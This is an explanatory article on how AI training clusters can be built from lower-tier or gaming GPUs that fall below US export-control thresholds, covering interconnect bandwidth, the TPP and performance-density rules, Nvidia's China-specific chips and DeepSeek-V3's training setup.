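# Training AI on many lower-tier or gaming GPUs below export-control thresholds

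## How chips are joined into a training cluster, and how export rules rate a chip

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly by rating each type of chip. The rules require a government license for chips that score above a threshold, but generally not for the rest. A buyer in China who can't get the best chips can instead buy many lesser ones and join them into one large computer. Buyers have done this, or planned to, with data-center chips that the American designer Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market, with gaming cards (consumer graphics boards) and with workstation cards (professional graphics boards, often on the same silicon as a gaming card but with more memory).

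Whether training AI on many lesser chips works depends partly on engineering and partly on law. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, and lesser chips tend to be worse at this. The export rules rate chips on some properties and not others, which determines which lesser chips a Chinese buyer can get.

### Why one chip is not enough

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers developed GPUs to draw video-game scenes, but they also suit neural networks because both jobs consist largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. The GPUs that AI companies want most are data-center chips, which usually have fast stacked memory and fast links to other chips. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, is the standard example. The RTX 4090, a gaming card from the same year, lacks stacked memory and dedicated links to other cards.

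A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training means finding good values for them. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and a program works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

The usual rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, roughly the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024. That comes to

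6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

An H100 can do at most about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and in practice it reaches perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 500 years to finish the training run, while a cluster of 4,096 would need about 45 days if each chip still reached 40 percent.

Even with five centuries to run, a single chip could not train a 70-billion-parameter model because it has too little memory. In the common training method, each parameter takes up 16 bytes because the chip has to store its value, its current correction, a more precise copy and two running averages. The whole model therefore needs 1,120 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and an RTX 4090 has 24 GB, so it takes 14 H100s or 47 RTX 4090s just to hold the model.

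### Three ways to divide the work

In each training step, the cluster processes a batch of text, often several million tokens, and then updates the parameters once. Engineers can split a step across chips in three basic ways.

Data parallelism splits the training text among chips. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The chips then average their corrections, called gradients, so that every copy gets the same update. There is one gradient value per parameter, so the chips exchange a lot of data, but they do so only once per step, and much of the exchange can run while they are still computing. A popular variant saves memory by dividing the parameters among the chips, but this requires more communication between them.

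Tensor parallelism splits each layer of a model across several chips. A language model is a stack of layers, 80 in this example, and most of the work in a layer is a few large matrix multiplications. Each chip takes a slice of the matrices and computes part of the result. The next operation needs the whole result, so the chips have to add up their partial results before any of them can continue. In the standard design this happens four times per layer for every piece of text, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. The chips have little else to do while they wait, so the delay is hard to hide.

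Pipeline parallelism assigns whole layers to different chips. For example, the first chip takes layers 1 to 20 and the next takes 21 to 40. Each chip passes on only the output of its last layer, and later sends back a correction of the same size. This method needs the least traffic between chips, but the last chip has no work until the first piece of text reaches it, and the first chip runs out of work before the others finish. With *p* stages and *m* pieces of text per step, the chips are idle for (*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1) of the time. With four stages, they are idle three-quarters of the time if there is one piece of text and a fifth of the time if there are twelve.

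Large runs combine the methods. The 4,096 chips might hold 128 copies of the model, with each copy cut into four pipeline stages and each stage spread over eight chips by tensor parallelism (128 × 4 × 8 = 4,096). Suppose each copy handles 12 pieces of 4,096 tokens per step, and the chips pass 16-bit numbers between layers that are 8,192 numbers wide. A step then takes about 1.6 seconds at 40 percent of peak, and the traffic in that time looks like this:

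| Method | Exchanges per step | Data each chip sends per step |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 960 | about 113 GB |
| Data parallelism | 1 | about 9 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism | 24 | at most 1.6 GB |

Because of this gap, engineers keep tensor parallelism inside one server, where the links are fastest, and run the other two methods over the slower network between servers. A server full of gaming cards doesn't have such fast links between its cards.

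### What a slow link costs

Besides arithmetic speed, two other speeds matter. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read and write its own memory, about 3.35 TB/s for the H100 and 1 TB/s for the RTX 4090. Interconnect bandwidth is how fast it can exchange data with other chips. The H100's dedicated connections, which Nvidia calls NVLink, carry 900 GB/s counting both directions. A card without them must use PCIe, the general-purpose slot on a computer's main board, which carries 64 GB/s for the RTX 4090.

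When one layer of the 70-billion-parameter model is split over eight H100s, each chip needs 2.7 milliseconds at peak speed to do the arithmetic for a 4,096-token text. Each chip also has to send about 470 MB in the four exchanges, which takes 1.0 millisecond over NVLink, at 450 GB/s in each direction, and 14.7 milliseconds over PCIe, at 32 GB/s. The arithmetic has to stop during an exchange, so the exchange time adds to the arithmetic time.

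Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that a training run puts to use. With NVLink the chips compute for 2.7 of every 3.7 milliseconds, a utilization of a little over 70 percent. With PCIe they compute for 2.7 of every 17.4, or about 16 percent. The arithmetic units are identical in the two cases, and the second cluster gets through roughly a fifth of the work. (Real figures run lower than 70 percent even with good links, because matrix multiplications seldom reach the theoretical peak and the other methods add losses of their own. For a big run, 40 percent is respectable.)

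A slow link reduces utilization more for a fast chip than for a slow one. With eight chips that match the arithmetic speed of an RTX 4090, about 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second, in the same PCIe machine, the arithmetic takes 16.3 milliseconds and the exchanges still take 14.7. Utilization is therefore 53 percent, compared with 16 percent for the H100s. But the layer takes 31 milliseconds, about eight times as long as on H100s with fast links, so high utilization in a cluster of weak chips does not mean that the cluster is fast.

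Memory is also a problem. Each chip in the layout above has to hold 35 GB, but the RTX 4090 has only 24 GB, so engineers would have to split the model into more parts. They would also use less tensor parallelism and more pipeline and data parallelism, which recovers some of the loss. Much of the case for or against lower-tier chips depends on how much this recovers, which is an experimental question.

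### Why inference is less demanding

Copies of a finished model do not need to exchange anything, because there are no corrections to average. A company can serve twice as many users by setting up twice as many copies, even in different buildings. Chips need to communicate only when the model is too big for one chip and each copy is split across several. At 8 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 GB, which just fits on one H100 or can be split across four RTX 4090s. The largest models need far more chips per copy, with fast links between them, but still far fewer than the thousands in a training cluster.

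Memory bandwidth is usually the tighter limit. To produce a token, the chip must read all the parameters from memory, and reading 70 GB at 3.35 TB/s takes 21 milliseconds no matter how fast the arithmetic is. One reading can serve many users at once, which is how companies make this affordable. A chip with weak arithmetic and fast memory can be very good at inference, which is why US officials turned to memory bandwidth in 2025.

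Training and inference overlap. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, much of the computing goes into producing the attempts. That part is inference, and it can run on scattered hardware for the same reasons other inference can.

### How the rules score a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. Its main measure of a chip is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

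TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

with the results for all processing units on the chip added together. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The bit length is that of the numbers going into the multiplication. The 2 reflects a convention of datasheets, which count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so in practice one can take the datasheet figure and multiply it by the bit length. Where a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Manufacturers also advertise speeds for "sparse" matrices, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. Those don't count.

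For the H100 the datasheet gives 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, both without sparsity. Either way the score is about 15,800:

989 × 16 ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

Halving the width of the numbers doubles a chip's speed, but the score multiplies speed by bit length, so it stays the same. The RTX 4090 reaches 660.6 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its score is 660.6 × 8 ≈ 5,285. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* rounds the speed to 660 and gives a score of 5,280. Both scores are above 4,800, the main threshold in the 2023 rule.

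By this score, one H100 equals three RTX 4090s, but the score overstates how well the gaming card performs in training. Training programs usually multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running sum in 32 bits for accuracy, and the RTX 4090 runs at half speed in that mode. That gives the 165 trillion operations in the earlier example, a sixth of the H100's figure. The TPP formula uses the bit length of the numbers being multiplied, not of the running sum, so it doesn't reflect the slowdown.

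The formula also excludes memory size and speed. The October 2022 rule set a separate 600 GB/s limit on a chip's links, but BIS dropped it a year later and introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area.

### Licenses, and the number that nobody counts

A license is the government's permission for a particular export to a particular recipient. The requirement also covers chips from foreign factories that use American equipment, including the Taiwanese plants that make Nvidia's chips. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, sorts chips under the 2023 rule into three classes. The most capable data-center chips need a regular license, and for China BIS applied a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse most applications. Gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some weaker data-center chips, come under a lighter procedure in which the exporter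 applies at least 25 days before shipping to China. The rest need no license unless another rule applies, for example because the buyer is on a blacklist. A below-threshold chip is one whose rating or class puts it in this last group.

The license requirement lets officials consider quantity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit, including Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100. One condition caps total shipments of the product to China and Macau at half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.

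Chips below the threshold require no application, so no such condition applies to them. Seven data-center chips with a TPP of 2,300 each add up to 16,100, slightly more than an H100, but the rule still rates each one at 2,300. BIS did foresee the crudest way to exploit this. CSET explains that chips on the same circuit board are counted together, so a manufacturer can't split one big chip into several small ones and mount them side by side. Chips on different boards are not added together, so apart from a separate control on supercomputers, a hall with 10,000 boards had no score of its own under these rules. CSET suspects that officials were worried about people combining many weaker chips in this way when they extended the controls to weaker data-center chips in 2023.

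A count would also be hard to check, because someone would have to know where the chips ended up. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, points out that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials can reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country. With a rule about individual chips, an exporter can at least check compliance from a datasheet.

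For most of this period the rules also did not cover rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS narrowed that position in November 2026 and announced the change in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), where "super intelligence" means AI. Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center providing companies headquartered in China with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This limit counts the combined performance of a cluster, but the requirement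 applies to chips already on the control list, so a data center full of below-threshold chips appears to fall outside it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the last two rules in the sequence in January 2025. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set out a worldwide licensing system, which the next administration declined to enforce and mostly rescinded in November 2026. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* covered the checks that chip factories must make on their customers.

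| Published | Title (long titles shortened) |
|---|---|
| October 13, 2022 (released October 7) | *Implementation of Additional Export Controls: Certain Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* |
| October 25, 2023 (released October 17) | *Implementation of Additional Export Controls: Certain Advanced Computing Items* |
| January 15, 2025 | *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* |
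| January 16, 2025 | *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* |
| January 15, 2026 | *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* |
| November 19, 2026 | Interim final rule on remote access, announced as *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* |

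## The A800 and H800: a limit on the links between chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the chip rule in October 2022. For the first year, a chip needed a license for China only if it met two conditions. Its processing score had to be 4,800 or more, by a formula close to the later TPP. It also had to be able to exchange 600 GB/s or more with other chips, counting all its connections in both directions but not its traffic with ordinary working memory. Exporters took both figures from the manufacturer's manuals and brochures. The link condition applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" such a speed, so Nvidia could not avoid the license requirement by slowing a chip's links if buyers could undo the slowdown by reprogramming the chip.

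The link condition kept gaming cards out of the rule. The RTX 4090 scores above 4,800, but its PCIe connection is far slower than 600 GB/s. The condition also let a manufacturer exempt a chip by reducing whichever of the two numbers mattered less to its customers.

### Slower links, nearly the same arithmetic

Nvidia had two chips above both limits, the H100 and its 2020 predecessor, the A100. The A100 was only just above them, with a score of 4,992 and NVLink connections that carried exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia could have exempted it from the controls by cutting its arithmetic performance by 4 percent, but the H100 would have needed a 70 percent cut. Slowing the links was enough for both chips, and Nvidia sold the slowed versions in China as the A800, from November 2022, and the H800, from 2023. Intel did something similar with its Gaudi2 chip, according to *All In*, Goujon and Kleinhans's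 2023 analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group.

| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 312 | 312 | 989 | 989 |
| Processing score | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.35 | 3.35 |

The H800 also has a PCIe connection of 128 GB/s, which brings its total to 528 GB/s, still under 600 GB/s. Nvidia also cut the chip's speed on 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI training doesn't use.

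Slower links matter more on faster chips. When one layer of the 70-billion-parameter model is split over eight H100s by tensor parallelism, the arithmetic takes 2.7 milliseconds and the exchanges between chips take 1.0. On H800s, whose links carry 200 GB/s in each direction, the exchanges take 2.4 milliseconds, so the chips do about a quarter less work in the same time. On the older A100 and A800 the arithmetic takes 8.6 milliseconds, so the A800 does only about 7 percent less work than the A100. A buyer who changed nothing in the software could make up the H800's loss by buying a third more chips.

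### DeepSeek-V3

The best-documented training run on these chips produced DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were then among the leading American models.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight, for 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). The main stage, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million of those hours, or about 54 days. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final stage, which made it useful as an assistant, took 5,000.

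The widely quoted cost of $5.576 million is this number of hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. It covers only the three training stages. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and does not reflect what the company paid for the chips. In the final stage, DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, and the 5,000 hours do not seem to include training the R1-series model. The figure is useful for comparing one final training run with another, but a company starting from nothing could not have built V3 for $5.6 million.

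### Arranging the model around the links

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token (37 billion of 671 billion). Of its 61 layers, 58 each contain 257 small networks, called experts, that do much of the computation. One of these experts processes every token. The model scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, picks the eight with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

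This saves a lot of arithmetic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers about the company's hardware, puts training at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

The drawback is the traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so in nearly every layer the numbers representing a token had to travel to the chips with the right experts and the results had to travel back. Data moved within a server over NVLink, at about 160 GB/s in practice, and between servers over InfiniBand, a type of data-center network, at no more than 50 GB/s per chip. If the chips had alternated between computing and communicating, they would have spent about equal time on each.

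DeepSeek reduced the traffic by sending each token to at most four servers. Each server held 32 of a layer's 256 experts. The program added up the token's two best expert scores on each server, kept the four servers with the highest sums and picked the eight best-scoring experts from those. The token then crossed the network once per server, and NVLink carried it to the individual experts. Without a cap, a token whose experts were spread at random would have needed 5.3 servers on average, so the cap saved roughly a quarter of the network traffic, but it sometimes excluded an expert with a better score. DeepSeek also halved the volume of data sent to the experts by using 8-bit numbers, though the results came back at 16 bits.

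Most of the remaining traffic took place while the chips were computing. DeepSeek's schedule, called DualPipe, pairs a piece of text in the forward pass with another in the backward pass. While a chip does the arithmetic for one, it sends and receives data for the other. The schedule requires two copies of the parameters in memory, and the chips are still idle while the pipeline fills and empties. Zhao and colleagues measured 2.1 seconds of this idle time in a 19.9-second training step.

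DeepSeek did without tensor parallelism in training, and the engineers give the H800's limited NVLink speed as the reason.

Moving the data also took up part of the chip. An H800 has 132 processing units, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them, or 15 percent, to pass data between the network and NVLink, add up results and convert number formats. The matrix multiplication circuits in those 20 units went unused. The engineers wrote parts of the code for this work in PTX, a low-level instruction language for Nvidia chips, to keep it from interfering with the other units.

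### What the limit cost DeepSeek

DeepSeek did not publish a run of the same model on H100s, so one can only estimate the loss from the slower links. The run achieved 43.7 percent of the H800s' peak 16-bit speed, or 38.9 percent leaving out some attention operations that a program can skip. Either number is respectable for a large run, but both somewhat overstate utilization, because DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications at 8 bits, where the chip is twice as fast. The result shows that a company could train a very good model on H800s with reasonable efficiency, but not that the slower links were harmless.

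The export rule explains only some of DeepSeek's engineering. The slowest link in its cluster was the network between servers, which the rule had not slowed, and buyers of H100s had the same problem. Zhao and colleagues describe the eight fast network cards in each server as compensation for the slower NVLink, but Nvidia's own DGX H100 server also has eight such cards.

NVLink even had spare capacity. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates that in the time the network needed to deliver a token to four servers, NVLink could have passed it on to 13 experts, but the model used eight. The server cap and the overlapping schedule would therefore have been useful on H100s too, and some of the 20 processing units would still have had to move data.

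The rule mainly made tensor parallelism slower. In the standard design, this slowdown cuts throughput by about a quarter. DeepSeek probably lost less, because it built a model that didn't need tensor parallelism. A loss of a full quarter would have amounted to about 700,000 GPU-hours, or $1.4 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. The company also had to pay the engineers who wrote the communication software, and there is no public figure for that.

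The number of chips may have limited DeepSeek more than the links between them. Its network design could connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand. They do not name the constraints, but one was probably the end of legal H800 sales in October 2023, and a separate rule on supercomputers may have been another.

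### Why BIS dropped the link condition

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link condition in its October 2023 rule, more than a year before DeepSeek-V3 came out. BIS wrote in the rule that it had learned of chips outside the original limits with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In its press release, it said it removed "interconnect bandwidth" based on public comments, recent technology and an analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. (In one reply to a commenter in the rule, BIS says it is keeping the parameter, but the new control text doesn't contain it.) CSET points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this parameter.

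BIS replaced the limit on links between chips with a test of performance density. It kept the score of 4,800, which was now enough on its own to bring a data-center chip under the full license requirement, and this covered both the A800 and the H800. The restrictions on such chips took effect on October 23, 2023, according to Goujon and Kleinhans. By then Nvidia had been selling the A800 for almost a year, and the chips already in China stayed there.

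### Would a stricter limit have worked?

BIS could have lowered the link limit instead of abolishing it, and there is a reasonable case for this because 600 GB/s was generous. The limit matched the A100's link speed and let Nvidia sell a chip with three times the A100's arithmetic throughput and two-thirds of its NVLink speed.

If BIS had set the limit so low that Nvidia had to remove NVLink, only the PCIe connection would have remained, with 64 GB/s in each direction. In the standard design, eight H100s limited to PCIe would have done a little over a third of the work of eight normal ones. In DeepSeek's design, without NVLink to distribute tokens inside a server, each token would have had to cross the network once for each of its eight experts, instead of once for each of four servers. This would have doubled the traffic, which already took about as long as the arithmetic, so the run could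 have taken up to twice as long, or some 5.6 million GPU-hours.

Slow links also limit how quickly a trained model can answer. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a model like V3, spread over chips with 50 GB/s network connections, can produce at most 67 tokens per second for a user. On Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 newer chips at 900 GB/s in each direction, the maximum would be about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical and assume that exchanging data between chips takes at least as long as the arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues note that the arithmetic usually takes longer with long texts, so the real gap is smaller.

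For training, though, engineers have alternatives to designs that need fast links, and the case for a stricter limit assumes they would not switch. The 70-billion-parameter model can do without tensor parallelism if each of its 128 copies becomes a pipeline of 32 single chips, with two or three layers per chip. If each copy processed only 12 pieces of text per step, this long pipeline would be idle 72 percent of the time (31/43). With 120 pieces, it would be idle 21 percent of the time (31/151). The full batch would then be very large, at 128 × 120 = 15,360 pieces, or 63 million tokens, but DeepSeek used a batch of this size for most of V3's training.

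Link speed hardly matters in this arrangement, because a chip computes for about 50 milliseconds on each piece and takes only one millisecond to pass the result to the next chip over PCIe. The cluster loses more time because the chips can't store all the intermediate results for so many pieces and have to recompute some, which can add a third to the arithmetic, and because 80 layers don't divide evenly among 32 chips. By a rough calculation, it would still lose only 15 to 30 percent of its throughput compared with the same batch on full NVLink, rather than nearly two-thirds.

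BIS would have had to set the limit far below the speed of an ordinary PCIe slot to disrupt a pipeline like this. A two-part test with such a low limit would also have covered the RTX 4090, even though one advantage of a link condition was that it spared gaming cards.

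## The performance-density rule of October 2023

After BIS dropped the link condition, a limit on TPP alone would have let manufacturers avoid the controls by making smaller chips. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 on a die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits) of 814 square millimeters. If Nvidia had divided the design into four chips, each would have had a TPP of about 3,960, under the threshold of 4,800. A buyer could have put the four chips on separate boards and connected them with cables.

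The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added performance density (PD), which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by die area. A chip with a quarter of an H100's TPP and a quarter of its die area would have the same PD as the H100, 19.45. In the rule, BIS wrote that the measure "prevents the workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

PD also helped BIS control weaker chips without controlling old ones. CSET thinks officials wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600, which on its own would have caught discontinued data-center chips and many gaming cards. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000, but its die is as large as the H100's, so its PD is only 2.45, according to Goujon and Kleinhans.

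### The tiers

The area in the formula is the total area of all logic dies with non-planar transistors. Logic dies do the computing, and manufacturers have generally used non-planar transistors since the 16-nanometer generation. Dies made by older methods don't count, so a manufacturer can't lower a chip's PD by adding a cheap one to the package. According to CSET, a Commerce Department official clarified in November 2023 that memory caches on a logic die count toward the area but separate memory stacks do not. Circuits that the manufacturer has switched off also count, because the definition covers the whole die.

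The rule has four tiers. The last two columns give the requirement for shipping a chip to China.

| TPP | PD | Designed or marketed for data centers | Other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | license | notification |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | license | none if TPP is under 4,800 |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | notification | none |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | notification | none if TPP is under 4,800 |
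| anything else | | none | none |

Goujon and Kleinhans point out that the 5.92 threshold is just under the A100's PD of 6.04. A 4 percent cut in the A100's performance would have brought its TPP below 4,800 and its PD down to 5.81. The chip would then have needed only a notification, though BIS could still have objected to the shipment.

The practical ceiling for a data-center chip that needs no paperwork is a TPP of just under 2,400. Above that, PD has to stay below 1.6, which requires a total die area of at least 1,500 square millimeters. Standard chipmaking equipment can print a single die of only about 858 square millimeters, so the manufacturer would have to join two or more large dies to make a rather weak chip.

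The rule doesn't restrict chips with a TPP under 1,600, whatever their density. A tenth of an H100, with a TPP of 1,583 on 81 square millimeters, would therefore need no license, and ten such chips would contain as much silicon as one H100. The rule requires smaller chips than a TPP limit of 4,800 alone would, but it doesn't prevent a large chip from being divided into small ones. Very small chips are unattractive, however, because each needs its own memory, board and network connection, and more of the data has to leave the chip.

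The top tier's thresholds still applied in 2026, according to the Compute Law Blog. By then BIS was reviewing license applications for some chips in that tier case by case, including the H200. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* reports that this also applied to AMD's MI325X.

### Four chips under the rule

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | PD | Sold for | Requirement for China in 2023 |
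|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | data centers | license |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | data centers | none |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | gaming | notification |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 | gaming | none |

The L4 is a small Nvidia card for inference and video. It can do 242 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 242 × 8 = 1,936, an eighth of the H100's. But its die is small enough that its PD is above 5.92, which put it in the same tier as the H100.

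The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the rule came out, has a higher TPP than the L4 and needed no license. Its TPP is just under 2,400, so the third row of the tier table doesn't apply, and its PD is below 3.2, so the fourth doesn't either. By these two numbers it resembles a slightly better V100. But it has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and the full 900 GB/s of NVLink, neither of which the rule measured. (BIS added a license requirement for the H20 in 2025.)

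The RTX 4090 has a TPP above 4,800, but it is a gaming card, so it needed a notification instead of a license. The RTX 4090D, which Nvidia cut down by about a tenth for China, needed neither. If Nvidia had sold the 4090D for data centers, it would have needed a license because of its PD of 7.7.

Nvidia sells a data-center card for China, the L20, that uses this die. The die measures 609 square millimeters, so the card's TPP had to be below 1,949 to keep its PD under 3.2. The L20's TPP is 1,912, whereas Nvidia could offer Chinese customers a gaming card with the same die and a TPP of 4,707.

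### What a lower density costs

A designer can lower PD by disabling part of a die or by spreading the same computing power over a larger one. Nvidia used both methods in its China cards. The L20 has almost the same TPP as the L4 but more than twice the die area, so its PD is about 3.1, compared with 6.6 for the L4. The H20 has a full H100-sized die but performs only 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit matrix multiplication, compared with the H100's 989 trillion. Nvidia cut other functions much less. The H20 runs ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which hardly affects the TPP, at about two-thirds of the H100's speed.

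It takes 6.7 H20s to match the TPP of one H100:

| | One H100 | 6.7 H20s |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Logic silicon (mm²) | 814 | about 5,440 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 700 | about 2,670 |

The H20s therefore need nearly seven times as much silicon and almost four times as much power for the same peak arithmetic. The L20's power rating is also almost four times the L4's, at 275 watts compared with 72. Low density doesn't have to be this inefficient, since a large die running slowly can use less energy per operation than a small one running fast. But some of the power goes to memory and other circuits that don't add to the TPP. Some of the L20's extra power, for example, supports nearly three times the L4's memory bandwidth.

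Large dies also cost more per square millimeter, because a single defect can ruin a bigger piece of silicon. Goujon and Kleinhans compare a small phone chip with the A100, assuming 20 random defects on each wafer (the disc that manufacturers cut into dies). The phone chip's wafer yields 580 good dies out of 600, and the A100's yields 46 out of 66. The phone chip's wafer has about 50 percent more usable silicon by area. The extra cost is smaller for a chip like the H20, because Nvidia disables part of the die anyway and can choose a part that is defective.

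The extra silicon is probably not a large expense for the buyer. If a finished wafer costs $17,000 and yields 60 dies the size of the H20's, each die costs less than $300, so 6.7 of them cost about $1,900. A data-center chip sells for far more than its logic die costs. The additional memory, packaging, boards, networking and electricity cost the buyer more than the extra silicon does.

The density rule therefore made aggregating chips more expensive without limiting how much computing power could be aggregated. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* estimates that manufacturers had legally shipped more than a million chips designed for China to "skirt the line", including the H20 and AMD's MI308X. A million chips with the H20's TPP would have the same total TPP as about 150,000 H100s. That comparison doesn't account for how well the chips would work together, but the H20 has the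 fast links that gaming cards lack.

### The exemption for gaming cards

The density tiers apply only to chips "designed or marketed" for data centers. BIS kept the TPP threshold of 4,800 for all other chips. The RTX 4090 was then the only gaming card above that threshold.

BIS said it wanted to keep the lower tiers from covering more and more ordinary chips as technology improved. For example, a TPP limit of 1,600 would not have covered Nvidia's mid-range gaming card from 2020, the RTX 3070 (about 1,300), but would have covered its 2023 successor, the RTX 4070 (about 1,870). According to CSET, another reason for the exemption is that gaming cards are harder to use in data centers for training large models.

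The word "or" in "designed or marketed" means that a manufacturer can't get the exemption just by changing the label. BIS considers whether a chip has data-center features, such as a socket for fast connections, and whether press releases or datasheets promote it for data centers. Thea Rozman Kendler, then the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, said a chip could count as a data-center product on its technical characteristics alone. Tom's Hardware gives the example of an RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card with the same die as the L4. With a cooler suited to tightly packed servers, the card would count as a data-center board whatever its name. (The article gives this card the L4's TPP of 1,936. Its higher clock speed actually brings it to about 2,570, which is still under 4,800.)

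The exemption depends on how the manufacturer designs and markets the card, not on how the buyer uses it. Nvidia's driver license prohibits using its gaming cards in data centers, but a buyer who ignores the license, even with a thousand cards, doesn't change how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies them. In January 2025, BIS added a note to the top tier that requires chip factories to presume that an advanced chip belongs in that tier and is meant for data centers, unless certain conditions for showing otherwise are met. This makes it harder for an unknown design company to pass off an AI chip as something else, but it doesn't affect genuine gaming cards.

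The lighter procedure for gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more is called License Exception Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies review the notification during a 25-day waiting period. If they have no objection, BIS's online system issues a confirmation number. Otherwise, the exporter can't use the exception. Later shipments under the same purchase order need no new notification. Exporters may not use the exception for military customers or purposes.

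Although BIS calls this a notification, it can refuse the export, and CSET describes the procedure as an expedited license with an unknown standard of review. For large orders, the procedure has an advantage over a threshold because officials can see who is buying. It doesn't apply to a card with a TPP of 4,707, however many the customer orders, or to exports to most other countries. In CSET's example, an exporter could send RTX 4090s to a subsidiary of China's Baidu in Vietnam without notifying BIS.

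### What a lower threshold would catch

BIS could lower the TPP limit of 4,800 for gaming cards, or abolish the exemption and apply the density tiers to every chip. Either change would affect ordinary products, such as Nvidia's RTX 50 series from 2025. Nvidia advertises the speed of these cards for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Sparsity doesn't count toward TPP, so the TPP is half the advertised speed multiplied by four, the number of bits. The RTX 5080 therefore has a TPP of 1,801 ÷ 2 × 4 = 3,602.

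| Product | TPP | Die area (mm²) | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 |
| RTX 5090, laptop version | 3,648 | 378 | 9.7 |
| RTX 5080 | 3,602 | 378 | 9.5 |
| AMD RX 9070 XT | 3,114 | 357 | 8.7 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 2,812 | 378 | 7.4 |
| RTX 5080, laptop version | 2,668 | 378 | 7.1 |
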